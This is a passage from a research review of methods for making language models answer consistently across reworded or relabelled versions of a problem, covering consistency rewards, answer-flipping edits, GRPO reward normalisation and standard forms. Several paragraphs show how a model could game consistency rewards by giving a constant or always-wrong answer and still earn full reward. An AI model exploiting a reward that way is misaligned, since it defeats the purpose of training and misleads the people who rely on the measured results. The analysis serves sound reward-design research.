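| Matches the vote on the other version | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |

Exchanging votes beat ordinary voting on three of the four sets. The large gains on GSM8K, a set of school problems, probably come partly from learning to present answers properly, since the untrained model did much better on the harder MATH500. Zhang and colleagues say a second version makes training less likely to collapse, but a model that answered 0 to every question would still earn full reward.

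For open-ended questions, a vague answer that fits any wording is the equivalent of a constant answer. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore adds a reward for informative answers and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The method in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) can include a reward for accuracy, but leaves it out when there is no single right answer.

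### Agreement with answers that must flip

Edits that change the right answer can catch models that always give the same answer, in training as well as in testing. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) trained models on true-or-false questions about photographs, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Mirroring the picture or swapping the two objects in the question flips the right answer, while cropping the picture around them leaves it unchanged. The training program combines such changes at random, and the combination determines whether the answers before and after should match or differ.

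A model that always says "true" gets no reward when the answers should differ, which is about half the time. A model that gets every question wrong is still rewarded, because it satisfies all the same relations as one that gets every question right. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 63.4 percent accuracy, so it was already closer to getting every question right than to getting every question wrong.

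After training on consistency alone, the model's accuracy was 76.8 percent, compared with 79.6 percent after training with the true answers. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 58.2 percent before training, 74.1 percent after training with consistency and 76.4 percent after training with true answers. In another experiment that trained one model on all four types of question, consistency gave 83.8 percent and true answers 86.5 percent. When the researchers replaced 20 percent of the true answers with wrong ones, accuracy after training with those answers fell to 82.6 percent, below the result for consistency.

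The model answers each version eight times, and the training program then pairs the answers. Random pairing would reward a guessing model half the time. Uscidda and colleagues instead choose the pairing with the fewest consistent pairs, which lowers the expected reward for guessing to about 0.2. This raised accuracy from 74.7 percent with random pairing to 76.8 percent.

They also tried two tasks with numerical answers, counting objects and estimating distances. None of the transformations for these tasks changes the answer, so a model that always gave the same answer would again earn full reward. On counting, the model scored 68.3 percent after training on consistency and 68.8 percent after training with the true answers. But the score gives partial credit, 1 minus the relative error, and the true counts range from 2 to 5. If all four counts are equally common, a model that always answers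 3 would score 71 percent. The counting result is therefore poor evidence that the consistency reward taught the model to count.

### Agreement added to correctness

When the true answers are available, training can reward correctness and agreement together. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then adds λ if the answer agrees with the answers to reordered versions of the question, or subtracts λ if it doesn't. Apart from small terms for length and format, a right answer that disagrees gets 1 − λ and a wrong one that agrees gets λ − 1, so the right answer gets the higher reward as long as λ is less than 1.

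Jiang and Zhai found that an agreement bonus may have no effect. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles in four versions, sampling four answers to each version. A right answer earned 1, and agreement with the other versions added at most 0.25. The training algorithm, GRPO, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of the four answers to that version, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

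| | Rewards | After subtracting and dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Without bonus | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| With a bonus of 0.2 for the right answers | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

The numbers in the last column are the same because a yes-or-no question allows only two different rewards within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how far apart they are.

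Jiang and Zhai then changed the algorithm so that all 16 answers formed one group and the bonus could have an effect. Adding the bonus raised agreement between versions by 1.8 percentage points in one run and 0.2 in another. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed agreement by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so these gains are not a clear improvement. The majority answer was almost always the right one, so rewarding agreement pushed the model in nearly the same direction as rewarding correctness.

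Rewarding correctness alone had a much larger effect. On twelve types of comparison that weren't in the training data, agreement between versions rose from 60 percent to between 81 and 84 percent. A separate reward for agreement therefore seems most useful when nobody knows the right answers.

### Converting problems to a standard form

The last remedy is to remove the differences before the model sees the problem. A program converts every version of an instance to the same text, so that

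c(gx) = c(x)

for every transformation g, where c is the conversion. Take a path of three nodes. Depending on the numbering, its sorted edge list is (1, 2), (1, 3) or (1, 2), (2, 3) or (1, 3), (2, 3). If the program tries every numbering and keeps the list that comes first in dictionary order, it always produces (1, 2), (1, 3). If the answer names nodes, the program has to translate it back.

Trying every numbering quickly becomes impractical, since ten nodes can already be numbered in 3.6 million ways. Thushalika and colleagues suggest standard labels as a possible safeguard for questions about whether two graphs are isomorphic, but didn't test them. Comparing the graphs' standard forms as strings would answer such a question without a language model, because the forms are identical exactly when the graphs are isomorphic.

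Asking the model to do the conversion itself is easier. Hao and colleagues gave o3 100 competition problems with garbled variable names. A short instruction to rename the variables to clear, standard symbols raised accuracy from 48 to 58 percent, though this could be chance (p = 0.077). With a longer instruction that also asked for a written summary of the new names, accuracy was 53 percent.

*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a standard form for logic problems called a reduced ordered binary decision diagram. The diagram tests whether each fact is true, always in the same order, and leaves out tests that make no difference. For (a ∨ b) ∧ c, it tests a first and, if a is true, skips to c. If a is false, it tests b, and then tests c only if b is true. The equivalent formula (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c) produces the same diagram.

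After fine-tuning on 1,500 problems with rules in "if … then" form, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 19.0 percent of 900 new problems when the test mixed several kinds of logically equivalent rewriting. Adding a written description of the diagram to the prompt raised this to 21.3 percent. Accuracy on the rewritten problems barely changed, from 63.5 to 63.9 percent, so a standard form evidently doesn't help if the model has trouble reading it.

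Liu and colleagues had more success with a separate neural network that turns the diagram into a list of numbers and feeds the list into the language model's layers. This reduced the share of changed answers for all three training methods they tried.

| Training method | Changed answers without diagram | Changed answers with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 30.6% | 13.9% |
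| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.1% | 16.6% |

Accuracy improved much less than consistency, rising from 62.7 to 66.8 percent on the rewritten problems with GRPO. The diagram also doesn't standardise names, because the network starts from the wording of each fact, which renaming changes.

A standard form can also help in training. *CARAT* (2026), a study of language models for materials science, trained two models on the same data, once in an expanded form and once in a standard one. The standard form raised the score on the study's main task by 11.8 percentage points. The standard form also removes redundant information, so the gain may not come from consistency alone.

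Converting every version of a problem to a standard form makes the usual relabelling test uninformative about the model, because the model receives the same text each time. A violation can come only from the converter or from random variation in the model's answers. If the model misreads the standard form, it will tend to make the same mistake on every version, and the tester needs an answer key or a different metamorphic relation to find it.
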